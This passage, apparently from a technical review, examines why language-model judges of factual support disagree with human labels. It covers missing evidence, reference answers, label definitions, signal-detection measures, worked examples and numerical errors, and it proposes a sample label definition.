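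Using a second model to settle disputes saves time, but it misses some errors. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 800 claims from peer reviews, and a person settled the disagreements. The person sided with GPT-5-mini in about 49% of the disagreements and with Claude in about 41%. Both models were wrong in the remaining 10% or so.

### When annotators saw more than the judge

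A label based on the whole source can be wrong for a judge that sees only part of it. Li and colleagues think this causes 26.8% of the errors they counted, or about 86 of 321. In several of their datasets, annotators read a whole web page and copied out the passage they found useful. The judge received only that passage, but the annotators could use the rest of the page to reach their verdict. Annotators also judged an answer's claims in order, so they had already read the earlier claims when they judged the later ones. Sometimes the support was spread so widely over a page that no short extract could contain it.

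This explanation is plausible, but the two examples that Li and colleagues print do not fit it well. The first is the claim that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of the American television show *Dancing with the Stars*. The extract, from a page about that season, says that "Pickler and her partner Derek Hough won the competition". The annotator chose "not supported", and GPT-3.5 accepted the claim. Li and colleagues side with the annotator because the extract does not give Pickler's first name, but anyone who had seen the whole page would presumably have known who she was and accepted the claim. Seo and colleagues treated the similar Terry Richardson case as ambiguous, which seems fairer to the judge.

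The second example, the claim about Ireland and the 2002 World Cup, doesn't fit either. The extract already supported the claim, and GPT-3.5 got the date wrong. Li and colleagues instead suggest that the full page might support it.

Li and colleagues did not rerun the judge with the full pages, so their 26.8% is an estimate from reading cases. An operator can test for missing evidence by giving a person only what the judge received. If that person can't reach the label either, the case belongs under missing evidence, and changing the judge's prompt won't help.

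### What a judge loses without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much withheld evidence matters by running the same judges with and without the evidence. Their "blind" judge received the text it had to check and usually a list of error types. On some datasets it also received the question or the earlier conversation. The "informed" judge received all of this plus the source. When the source was the task's instruction or a mathematics problem, the blind judge did not receive the task.

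In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A chatbot replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. The blind judge checked this reply three times and detected no errors. The informed judge found that one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims from the benchmark of Tang and colleagues. Without the document each claim was to be checked against, the models' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With the document, it was between 77.5% and 79.5%. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but the best model without the document still scored nearly 19 points lower than the worst model with it. Paying for a stronger model is therefore a poor way to make up for missing evidence.

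To separate the effects of different inputs, Kumar and colleagues ran a larger experiment on 166 answers to questions. They varied whether the judge saw the question, whether it saw the source, and whether it had a list of requirements defining what counts as an error. The judge was also either a language model or a program built around an entailment model. They tried all 16 combinations and calculated each input's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added.

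For the language model, the source raised recall (the share of marked errors that the judge found) by 32.2 percentage points, which was the whole gain in detection. The list of requirements mainly reduced false alarms, by 3.59 per error-free answer. The question improved neither measure.

The 0.322 is less solid than it looks because it comes from a later analysis of the language model alone. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that the source would matter most of the four factors, but the choice of judge had a larger effect on recall. This is because the entailment program rejects every claim when it has no source, and so "finds" every error.

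It also depends on how they decided whether a judge had found an error. The judges described errors in their own words, and another model matched the descriptions to the errors that people had marked. In a separate test on 400 answers, giving judges the source raised recall by 0.263 under this method but lowered it by 0.028 under a stricter rule based on quoted text. The stricter rule is also flawed because blind judges quote so much of an answer that they hit most errors by accident. The results on the 1,100 claims are more reliable because they need no matching.

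A judge that has the source may still be unable to use it. On summaries of long documents, adding the document raised Gemini's balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%. Asking Gemini to restate the document first lowered the score to 66.5%.

Missing evidence can do further damage when another model acts on the verdicts. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B revised its answers to 300 questions using Gemini's feedback. The share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73% with feedback from the blind judge and rose to 78% with feedback from the informed judge. It also fell, to 74%, when Llama was told to revise without any feedback, so the blind judge's comments may not have been the main cause of the loss. Such comments were clearly the main cause in a test of instruction-following, where the blind judge did not see the instructions. Its feedback cut the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, while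 revision without feedback raised it to 87%.

### Adding the question or a reference answer

Adding context does not always help a model judge whether evidence supports a claim. Li and colleagues looked into why adding the question had not helped GPT-3.5, and found that the model sometimes rejected supported claims because the evidence did not answer the question. Adding the full answer could cause similar errors.

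Showing the question to a judge that had no source made it less accurate, which Kumar and colleagues did not expect. On one set of short answers, adding the question to the answer lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 79.0% to 64.5%. The share of correct answers it flagged as wrong rose from 20% to 54%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question makes the judge think of its own answer and mark down anything different. This is not certain, because the two prompts also differed in wording.

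Leaving the question out doesn't always work, because a claim like "25 years old" depends on it. Rewriting such a claim as a full sentence before judging it would supply the missing context and probably avoid much of the distraction.

A reference answer, meaning a correct answer that someone has already written, is a tempting substitute for the source because many test sets include one. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini on 632 sentences from news summaries:

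| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5% | 80% |
| A reference summary | 55.2% | 85% |
| The article | 76.9% | 31% |
| The article and a reference summary | 61.8% | 70% |

Giving the judge only the reference summary did not help, and adding it to the article removed most of the benefit of providing the article. A good summary can include facts that another good summary leaves out. The judge seems to have treated facts missing from the reference as unsupported, even when it also had the article that supported them.

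The reference helped on questions with a single correct answer. Balanced accuracy was 91.9% with the reference alone, 85.2% with the source alone and 64.5% with neither. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer largely repeats it.

The same confusion can produce wrong labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines test sets in which a program labels answers to factual questions. If the program strictly checks whether an answer sticks to the reference, most of its mistakes are correct answers labelled as hallucinations. An operator who inherits such a test set should find out what the annotator or program compared each claim with.

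### Trimming and rearranging the source

If annotators saw a whole page and the judge saw only an extract, the judge can be given the page too. Experiments by Kumar and colleagues suggest that an extract can work nearly as well if it contains the right sentences. When they kept only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, recall fell from 0.927 to 0.908 and false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When they instead removed those sentences and kept everything else, false alarms nearly tripled.

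Irrelevant text did limited harm when the right source was also present. Adding ten unrelated documents lowered recall by 5 points. Replacing the source with one from a different question did much more harm, raising false alarms to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 for a judge with no source. If a judge suddenly rejects far more claims, the operator should check that each claim still has its own evidence attached.

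The form of the source also affects the judge's results. Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite one for every error it reported, which cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 but lowered recall by half a point.

They also tried arranging the evidence as a graph. A small entailment model compared the claims in an answer with sentences from the source, and a program recorded which sentences supported or conflicted with each claim. When they gave this graph to the language model as text, it caught more errors, raising recall to 0.979, but false alarms increased more than fivefold, to 18.4 per error-free answer.

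The graph did better when a program read errors directly from it, without a language model. On 390 answers, this method found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini with the source, and raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 for Gemini. But it handled paraphrase badly. It flagged 92% of correct summaries as wrong, because summaries mostly reword their source.

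## Misread label definitions, and how instructions and examples correct them

A judge can fail even when the labels are right and it has all the evidence, because it applies a different rule from the annotators. Yue and colleagues attributed about a fifth of GPT-4's errors to misreading the task or the label definitions. This looks like the easiest kind of error to fix, since the operator only needs to state the rule more clearly or show the judge some solved cases. Both remedies have raised scores in some experiments, but part of the gain seems to come from judges answering "supported" less often rather than understanding the label better.

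### Where judges and annotators draw different lines

GPT-4 misjudged a claim that Rockstar Games had not officially announced a release date for its video game *Grand Theft Auto 6*. The source gave late 2024 as the most likely date but added that "there is no official confirmation", which supports the claim. GPT-4 chose "not enough evidence" because the source did not confirm an official announcement. It seems to have treated the lack of an announcement, which is what the claim asserts, as a lack of evidence.

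A judge can also label a claim "refuted" just because the evidence doesn't mention it. This counts true claims as false and makes the model under test look less accurate than it is. To prevent this, *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedic text written by language models, allows the judge to answer "refuted" only if the evidence states something incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850.

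Thakur and colleagues gave partial support its own label, and GPT-4o used it much more than the human annotators did. Of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs, GPT-4o marked 2,421 as partially supported and 1,211 as unsupported, while the annotators marked 1,652 and 2,338. One disputed claim was that Taylor Swift became "less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices", and the passage quoted someone saying that "now she's way less naive". The annotator chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". GPT-4o was right by the written definition, since the passage supports the first half of the claim.

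The label definitions may have added to the confusion. The annotators' version reserved "no support" for a passage that is "completely irrelevant" and supports no part of the sentence, so a passage that is on topic but supports nothing fits none of their three labels. GPT-4o's version left out the word "irrelevant", so GPT-4o and the annotators were working from slightly different rules.

How much this matters depends on how an evaluation scores partial support. Thakur and colleagues give it half a point, as does the following year's evaluation, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). On that scale, the 6,742 pairs average 0.64 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.53 with the annotators'. Li and colleagues count partial support as "not supported". Under their rule, the averages would be 0.46 and 0.41, so the same labels would produce a gap about half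 as large.

Judges also confuse supporting a claim with being useful. GPT-3.5 sometimes did this when the prompt included the user's question, even though Li and colleagues' prompt said the question was only there to help it understand the claim and should not affect its judgement. A plain instruction was apparently not enough to prevent this mistake.

A judge can't guess from the word "supported" how closely a claim has to match the evidence. One prompt from Li and colleagues requires the evidence to support each part of the claim "directly and explicitly". Seo and colleagues, in their prompt without worked examples, told judges that a claim need only be "strongly implied". In the Amazon salary case from Yue and colleagues, the annotators treated a numerical difference of less than 0.2% as a contradiction.

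Datasets differ most clearly in how they label evidence that points both ways. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the judge must answer "conflicting evidence" whenever it reads some passages as supporting the claim and others as refuting it. *VeriTrail* (2025) had its annotators use a similar label only if the claim seemed about equally likely to be supported or refuted, or if it had two readings with different answers. Suppose the evidence is that face masks do not cause low oxygen in healthy people, with a warning about long use by patients with lung disease. For the claim that masks cause low oxygen, the first rule probably gives "conflicting" and the second "refuted". On datasets with only three labels, the first paper's system then converts "conflicting" to "not enough evidence".

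Papers also differ on how to treat facts that are true but absent from the source. FaithBench, a set of annotated summaries, labels such additions "benign" and originally counted them as acceptable. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) left them out of the test in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Seo and colleagues' prompt with worked examples classifies them as unsupported. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) has separate labels for "not mentioned" and "supplementary" sentences and, of the two, counts only supplementary sentences as faithful to the source.

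### A stricter judge is not always a better one

Suppose a judge estimates how strongly the evidence backs each claim and answers "supported" when the estimate passes some threshold. Supported claims get higher estimates on average, but some unsupported claims get higher estimates than some supported ones. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. It doesn't make the judge better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, because their estimates overlap as much as before.

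Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures these two things separately. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models with these formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of supported claims that a judge accepts, and FA is the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The judge's discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is 0 when the judge accepts both groups equally often and grows as the judge separates them better. The position of the judge's threshold, c, is negative when the judge leans towards accepting claims and positive when the judge leans towards rejecting them.

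Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without chain of thought on ExpertQA, the set of questions from domain experts. Half of the 612 claims are supported, so doubling their error figures, which are shares of all claims, gives the rate within each group:

| GPT-4 on ExpertQA | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances, share of all claims | 32.8% | 26.3% |
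| False rejections, share of all claims | 8.0% | 13.9% |
| Unsupported claims accepted (FA) | 65.6% | 52.6% |
| Supported claims rejected | 16.0% | 27.8% |
| Supported claims accepted (H) | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| c | −0.70 | −0.33 |
| Macro-F1 | 56.5 | 59.2 |

Without chain of thought, d′ is z(0.840) − z(0.656), or 0.99 − 0.40 = 0.59. With chain of thought, the two z-scores are 0.59 and 0.07, so d′ is 0.52. The drop is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of a rise. GPT-4 became less lenient, and macro-F1 rose by 2.7 points because GPT-4's errors were more evenly divided between the two labels. Someone who looked only at macro-F1 would have concluded that chain of thought made GPT-4 a better judge of these claims.

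On all seven datasets in the benchmark, chain of thought lowered GPT-4's false acceptances and raised its false rejections. Macro-F1 rose on five of them, but d′, calculated as before, rose on only two. One of the two was Stanford-GenSearch, a set of answers from search engines, where d′ rose from 1.05 to 1.23. So written reasoning sometimes helps a judge tell supported claims from unsupported ones, though less often than macro-F1 suggests.

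Fine-tuning had a much clearer effect on that dataset. Li and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on claims from the benchmark's training set, and its d′ without chain of thought rose from 1.15 to 1.86. The share of unsupported claims it accepted fell from 61% to 13%, and the share of supported claims it accepted fell from 92% to 77%. The threshold moved a long way here too, but that alone could not have reduced false acceptances this much without rejecting many more supported claims.

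These formulas assume that the judge's impressions vary equally within each group. If they don't, moving the threshold alone can change d′. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for unequal variation, which requires the model to give confidence ratings as well as verdicts. Each confidence level serves as a separate threshold, and comparing results across thresholds shows whether the assumption holds. With only one yes-or-no verdict per claim, differences of about 0.1 in d′ are best ignored.

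Moving the threshold can still be worthwhile. For example, an operator filtering training data may accept many false rejections to keep unsupported claims out. But the operator needs to know whether the judge is already too strict or too lenient. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* paired each of three language models with an entailment model and changed the verdict to "not enough evidence" whenever the two disagreed. Qwen3 was already too cautious, using that label for 63.9% of claims when it was the correct label for only 50.4%. The rule corrected 11 of its wrong verdicts and overrode 133 correct ones. Mistral was the most lenient of the three, accepting 179 claims that lacked enough evidence, compared with 35 for Qwen3. Even so, the rule corrected 77 of Mistral's wrong verdicts and overrode 178 correct ones.

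### What stricter prompts changed

Li and colleagues also tried to improve the instructions. Their basic prompt asked GPT-3.5 to check whether the reference supports the claim, explain its view and choose a label. They then added three instructions, one at a time:

- Break the claim and the reference into parts.
- Accept the claim only if the reference directly and explicitly supports every part, and avoid reading too much into the reference.
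- Summarise and infer where necessary, and don't be too strict about vague wording.

None of these prompts raised the overall scores much across the seven datasets. Li and colleagues conclude that the changes mostly reduced false acceptances while adding false rejections, or the reverse, as one would expect if the prompts only moved the threshold for acceptance.

This is weaker evidence against clear instructions than it seems, because the longest prompt is not very clear. It keeps the rule that a claim needing "significant interpretation" should probably fail, but adds that vague claims should be accepted if they are "still somehow inferencable". Under the same prompt, GPT-3.5 is also supposed to accept a claim if the reference offers "a thematic context" that supports it, so it could easily accept evidence that is merely on the right topic. None of the prompts includes a worked example.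 The experiment shows that asking GPT-3.5 to be stricter or more relaxed achieved little, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a precise definition, or about newer models.

The choice of label names can matter more. Yue and colleagues tried four wordings of the task with ChatGPT on their answers from the Bing search engine. Accuracy was 45.1% with a prompt written specifically for checking citations and 61.7% with one that used the terms of the older entailment task. They suspect the entailment prompt did better because ChatGPT's training included similar tasks. If so, common labels may work better than newly invented ones such as "extrapolatory", even if the definitions are identical.

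### Few examples, mixed results

Li and colleagues also suggested worked examples as a remedy for misread labels. Yue and colleagues had already tried three examples on the same Bing answers. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 51.4% with the citation-checking prompt but fell from 61.7% to 56.1% with the entailment prompt. The examples may have helped ChatGPT apply unfamiliar labels but interfered when it could already interpret the labels correctly, though one small test set can't establish this.

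Adding examples hardly changed GPT-4's overall accuracy, which went from 85.1% to 84.3%. If the examples had corrected the eight or so errors that Yue and colleagues blamed on misread labels, and caused no new ones, accuracy would have risen to about 88%. GPT-4's F1 on contradicted claims did improve, from 45.0 to 53.3, and its accuracy on a larger group of test cases, made by altering questions and sources, rose from 55.6% to 60.0%. These results only modestly support the idea that label errors are easy to fix with examples.

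### Nine examples and a new prompt

A later experiment by Seo and colleagues was more encouraging. They wrote a prompt with nine worked examples, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". They took the claims and documents at random from ANLI, a collection of difficult entailment problems, and from their own artificial set of claims that require combining several documents. Neither source overlapped with the test set. Models including Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o drafted the reasoning for the examples, and the researchers checked and revised it. They gave every judge the same nine examples.

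Eleven of the twelve models they tested improved on ClearFacts, the cleaned test set. The best result came from o1, whose macro-F1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7. To see whether the choice of examples mattered, Seo and colleagues made four more sets in the same way and tried them on four of the models:

| Judge | No examples | Nine original examples | Four other example sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.4 to 87.4 |
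| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 85.3 to 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 83.5 to 84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.4 to 75.1 |

Even the worst example set beat the prompt without examples for every model, so the gain does not depend on a lucky selection. But the examples may not account for the whole gain, because the two prompts also have different label rules. The prompt without examples lets the judge accept a claim that the document strongly implies, and it does not explain how "not attributable" differs from "contradictory". The prompt with examples defines all three labels and tells the judge to reject a claim if any information is missing and to use only the document. Separating the two effects would require testing the second prompt's rules without its examples.

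The new prompt also seems to have made judges stricter. On the ambiguous claims in GrayFacts, it cut o1's share of "supported" verdicts from about 85% to about 60%, GPT-4o's from 85% to 62%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56% to 39%. These figures are sums of the rates that Seo and colleagues list for each type of ambiguity. The drop is neither an improvement nor a loss, since the right answers to these claims are debatable.

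A change in threshold alone could in principle produce a gain as large as o1's. With equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, a lenient judge with a d′ of 2.3 and a c of −0.5 accepts 95% of the supported claims and 26% of the unsupported ones, for a macro-F1 of 84.5. Moving its threshold to the neutral point raises macro-F1 to 87.5 without changing d′. Macro-F1 can't show whether this happened to o1, so anyone repeating the experiment should record the error rates for supported and unsupported claims separately.

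The gains were also uneven. Seo and colleagues' main text and appendix conflict on this point, giving different scores for the same judges on the same groups of datasets. The appendix table that breaks down scores by source dataset suits this comparison better because it covers judges both with and without examples. In that table, o1's score with examples rose from 85.4 to 90.9 on AggreFact, a group of eleven datasets, but fell from 81.9 to 78.5 on CoverBench, whose evidence includes financial tables and structured data. On CoverBench, o3-mini also fell from 84.1 to 80.6 and Qwen2.5 32B from 76.3 to 73.1, while GPT-4o gained about a point.

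Seo and colleagues think nine examples cannot cover all the formats in CoverBench. This is plausible, but the cleaned set has only 238 CoverBench claims, so a fall of 3.4 points is roughly eight verdicts and might be chance. Either way, an operator whose evidence is mostly tables should use examples with tables and check that they help. Programs can also search for better instructions, and researchers have tried this on claims about tables.

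Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears to be the only model that did not improve. It lost about two points on AggreFact and more on a set of scientific claims, and barely changed on the rest. Without examples, it was already the strictest model on ambiguous claims, so it had less to gain from a prompt that made judges stricter.

### Examples from the same document

Tamber and colleagues tested a more specific kind of example. They used FaithBench, which has 75 articles, each summarized by ten language models. People have marked the unsupported passages in these summaries and the relevant part of the source for each. When the judge assessed a summary, the researchers also showed it the other nine summaries of the same article with all their annotations.

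The gains were large for strong judges. o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% with the best ordinary prompt to 84.0%, and GPT-4o's rose from 65.9% to 79.5%. Llama 3.1 8B did not benefit; its balanced accuracy was 60.9% before and 60.8% after.

In this case, discrimination clearly improved with examples. Without them, o3-mini accepted about 94% of the good summaries and 56% of the faulty ones, as calculated from the published scores. With them, it accepted 87% and 19% respectively, so its d′ rose from roughly 1.4 to 2.0.

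This does not show that o3-mini learned a better definition of "supported". Different models often make the same mistake about an article, so an annotation on one summary can reveal the answer for another. The method also needs annotated summaries of every article, so it works for a leaderboard that reuses a fixed set of articles but not for judging claims about new documents.

Even with these detailed examples, the judge rarely chose a middle label when people did. Tamber and colleagues offered "benign" as a third option for additions that are true but absent from the article, and the judge chose it for only 10 of the 84 summaries that people had labelled benign. It labelled 51 of the rest consistent with the article and 23 faulty. An operator who wants to allow common knowledge may get more reliable results by asking the judge about it in a separate question.

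### When the judge knows the rule and breaks it

Some label errors persist even when the prompt defines the label in detail and gives examples. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave judges four labels: supports, refutes, conflicting and not enough evidence. The prompt listed the conditions for "conflicting", told the judge not to choose a side in such cases, and included three examples with that label. Xu tested the judges on 150 claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC, all with "conflicting" as the correct label. A panel of three judges voting together still answered "supports" or "refutes" for 18.7% of the claims. Four newer judges, each working alone, did so for 21.3% to 48.0%.

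The judges made this mistake about as often when the right label was "not enough evidence". They seem to underuse both labels for undecided claims, whatever the reason a claim is undecided.

Xu also asked each judge, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two of the judges answered reliably enough to analyse. They reported a conflict in about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly taken a side, but in less than 12% of those on which they had correctly taken one. This suggests that the judges often detect the conflict but do not use it when choosing a label, in which case a longer definition of "conflicting" is unlikely to help. Asking the question separately and having a program assign the label might work better, though when Xu tried splitting up the judgement, some one-sided evidence was labelled as conflicting.

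Some of these errors may be disputes about whether the label is right. The face-mask claim mentioned earlier is one of Xu's examples, and the panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. Many careful readers would agree with the panel, because the exception concerns a small group of patients. The AVeriTeC paper does not report how well annotators agreed on the "conflicting" label, and Xu did not complete a planned check of the labels. The rates above are therefore uncertain estimates of how often judges are wrong.

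### Rewriting the rubric without human labels

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether disagreement between judges is a good way to find unclear instructions, using five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They broke each set of scoring rules into clauses, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. As a control, Claude also rewrote the same number of other clauses, chosen at random.

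On news summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with each other but not with human experts. Krippendorff's alpha among the judges, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, rose by 0.069. On medical conversations, the judges did not agree more with each other or with doctors. Han and Kim's tasks cover more than factual support, but an operator who edits a label definition faces the same risk. The rewrite may settle an unclear rule in a way that the annotators never intended, and the operator can detect this only by comparing the judges' labels with human ones.

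*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of rubric edits on two tasks, scoring essays and judging whether answers followed instructions. Representative examples and added context tended to bring models closer to human raters, while more complex rules tended to move them further away. The same edit could affect models differently, so a prompt tuned on one judge may not suit its replacement. For one essay topic, a version with more context, three examples and a separate request for each criterion raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all five criteria but significantly lowered Llama 3.1 70B's on three of them.

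### A sample definition

The definition below is an untested starting point for a judge with three labels. Based on these findings, it is short, uses familiar label names, and states what to do in the cases where judges and datasets most often differ.

> Decide whether the evidence supports the claim. Use only the evidence, simple arithmetic and the ordinary meanings of words. Do not consider whether the claim is true in general or whether it is a useful answer.
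>
> **Supported:** The evidence states every part of the claim, or every part clearly follows from it. The wording does not have to match. A number in the claim may be rounded from the number in the evidence.
>
> **Contradicted:** The claim and the evidence cannot both be true. Choose this label even if the evidence supports or does not mention other parts of the claim.
>
> **Not enough evidence:** Neither label above applies. This includes claims that are only partly supported.
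>
> Evidence for all three examples: "The bridge opened in May 1932 and cost £4.18 million."
>
> *Claim 1:* The bridge cost about £4.2 million. *Label:* Supported. £4.18 million rounds to £4.2 million.
>
> *Claim 2:* The bridge opened in 1932 and carried 11,000 cars on its first day. *Label:* Not enough evidence. The year matches, but the evidence does not mention cars.
>
> *Claim 3:* The bridge opened in 1931 and carried 11,000 cars on its first day. *Label:* Contradicted. The evidence gives a different year, and the missing information about cars does not change the label.

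Claims 2 and 3 differ only in the year, so comparing them shows exactly what turns missing evidence into a contradiction. The rule that contradiction takes priority is needed because some claims have one part that conflicts with the evidence and another that the evidence never mentions. The prompt with examples from Seo and colleagues does not settle such cases. It assigns "not attributable" if any information is missing and "contradictory" if any information conflicts, so claim 3 would qualify for both.

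Operators will want to change some of these choices. A judge of company accounts may need exact figures, which means removing the rounding rule and changing the label for claim 1 to "contradicted". A judge of medical answers may need permission to use standard abbreviations. If the evidence often both supports and contradicts a claim, the definition also needs a rule for such cases, such as choosing "not enough evidence" when neither side is clearly stronger. The examples should resemble the judge's real inputs, including tables or long passages if it will read them.

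## Errors with numbers, units and dates, and how code corrects them

The sample definition lets the judge use simple arithmetic and accept rounded numbers, so it only works if the judge can calculate and knows how much rounding to allow. In 2023, Yue and colleagues recommended outside tools for numerical and logical operations, and Li and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2024. But calculating is only one part of checking a number, and experiments that gave judges code have had mixed results.

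### The steps of a numerical check

To check a number, a judge has to do four things:

1. Find the relevant figures in the claim and the evidence, with their units.
2. Choose the operation that connects them, such as a sum, a percentage or a unit conversion.
3. Compute the result.
4. Compare the result with the claim, within some tolerance.

A calculator is certain to fix only calculation mistakes, and only if the judge has the right figures and chooses the right operation.

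A model can fail to find the right figures even when the text states them plainly. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered the numbers in claims to see whether models would notice. In their example, the evidence gives a company's 2020 revenue as 5,000,000 dollars and the altered claim says "fifty million dollars", but the model still answered "true". A program that turned both figures into digits would have compared 50,000,000 with 5,000,000 and rejected the claim.

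A judge can also fail to choose any operation at all, in which case a calculator does not help. The claim that water boils at 100°C matches a document that gives 212°F, since 1.8 × 100 + 32 = 212. But when Rao and Callison-Burch gave this pair to the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, it rejected the claim. They think it did so because the figure 100°C does not appear in the document.

A judge that does convert units can still make mistakes. A temperature of 10°C is 50°F, but a rise of 10°C is a rise of 18°F. If the claim is about a rise and the judge sends "10°C" to a conversion tool, the tool will convert it as a temperature and return 50°F instead of 18°F.

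Dates have the same problem. In the earlier example about George Harrison's age, 1968 minus 1943 gives 25, which is right because he was born in February and the album came out in November. If the album had come out in January 1968, he would have been 24, but the subtraction would still have given 25. Code should therefore compare full dates where the evidence gives them.

The earlier example about Ireland and the World Cup was a computing error, since GPT-3.5 only had to subtract 24 from 2026.

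The clearest comparison error is the Amazon salary case, where GPT-4 accepted figures that were "very close" and the annotators wanted them to be equal. A calculator can show that the two differ by $217, or 0.16%, but somebody has to decide whether that is too much. Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng (2026) allow a far larger gap in *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents*. They discuss a claim that a company increased a loan facility to $750 million, where the evidence lists $460 million drawn and $269.2 million available. The total is $729.2 million, which leaves a gap of 2.8%, about 17 times the one in the salary case. One of their models rejected the claim, and they count this as a mistake because financial reports often round.

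The difference may come from guarantees rather than rounding, since guarantees often take up part of a loan facility without counting as either drawn or available. If so, the judge was wrong to assume that the drawn and available amounts should add up to the whole facility.

Yue and colleagues' category of symbolic operations also includes tasks without arithmetic, such as checking whether Andrew Ng is in a list of authors. Code can do this exactly, but a strict match will miss "A. Ng" and "Ng, Andrew", so the operator again has to specify which forms of a name count as equal.

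### How models handle altered numbers

Aarnes and Setty started from 260 true claims that fact-checkers had paired with evidence. They changed the numbers in several ways, checked the results by hand, and asked models whether each claim was true or false. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples. GPT-5, o3 and this version of Qwen3 reason before answering, while this version of Gemini 2.5 Flash does not.

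| Claim | Correct answer | GPT-5 | o3 | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | True | 76.2 | 75.8 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Range that contains the right number | True | 73.4 | 77.7 | 78.2 | 43.9 |
| Range that excludes the right number | False | 92.0 | 91.0 | 87.6 | 93.1 |
| Wrong number, written in words | False | 86.4 | 85.0 | 78.2 | 83.6 |
| Minus sign added to a percentage | False | 33.3 | 25.5 | 34.0 | 54.9 |
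| Digits replaced by # signs | False | 19.7 | 21.6 | 12.4 | 25.8 |

Gemini makes a comparison error when it rejects correct ranges. If the figure in the evidence is 25% and the claim gives "between 20 and 30 percent", the claim is vaguer than the evidence but still supported. Gemini accepted fewer than half of these claims, although it accepted 83% of the originals. Acceptance rates for the three reasoning models fell much less or not at all. A program could check such claims by testing, in this example, whether 20 ≤ 25 ≤ 30.

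Wrong numbers written as words are more worrying, because GPT-5 missed about one in seven and Qwen3 missed more than one in five. The results in the last two rows look even worse, but they are weaker evidence. A claim whose number is hidden does not contradict anything, so "not enough evidence" would be a better label than "false". The minus signs appeared in only 51 claims, and many models treated them as typing errors, which is reasonable.

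Aarnes and Setty then added an example of each alteration to the prompt. Qwen3's score on wrong numbers written in words rose from 78% to 90%, but its acceptance of unaltered true claims fell from 86% to 71%. Like the stricter prompts in the previous section, the examples seem to have raised its threshold for accepting claims as well as improving its reading of numbers.

### Whether current models still miscalculate

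Language models make arithmetic mistakes, at least with long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to add two random numbers and write only the answer. They tested 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without code, every model became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits.

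Two slips account for 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's. Sometimes the model lined the numbers up wrongly, as if one of them had extra zeros at the end. In other cases it carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. These carrying errors occurred more or less independently. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability *p*, its chance of getting a sum with *n* such carries right is

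(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the error rate is 0.5% per borderline carry, the chance of getting ten of them right is about 95%. Claims rarely involve 20-digit numbers, but adding up a long column in a company's accounts can involve as many carries.

Small models struggle with much shorter numbers. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five of them on 16,991 multiplications of up to three digits by four, with no tools and no room to write out their working. The models got between 25% and 61% right. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average. Such near misses are a problem in a judge because the wrong figure looks plausible to anyone reading its reasoning. They lead to false rejections if the judge requires an exact match, and may go unnoticed if it allows a margin of error.

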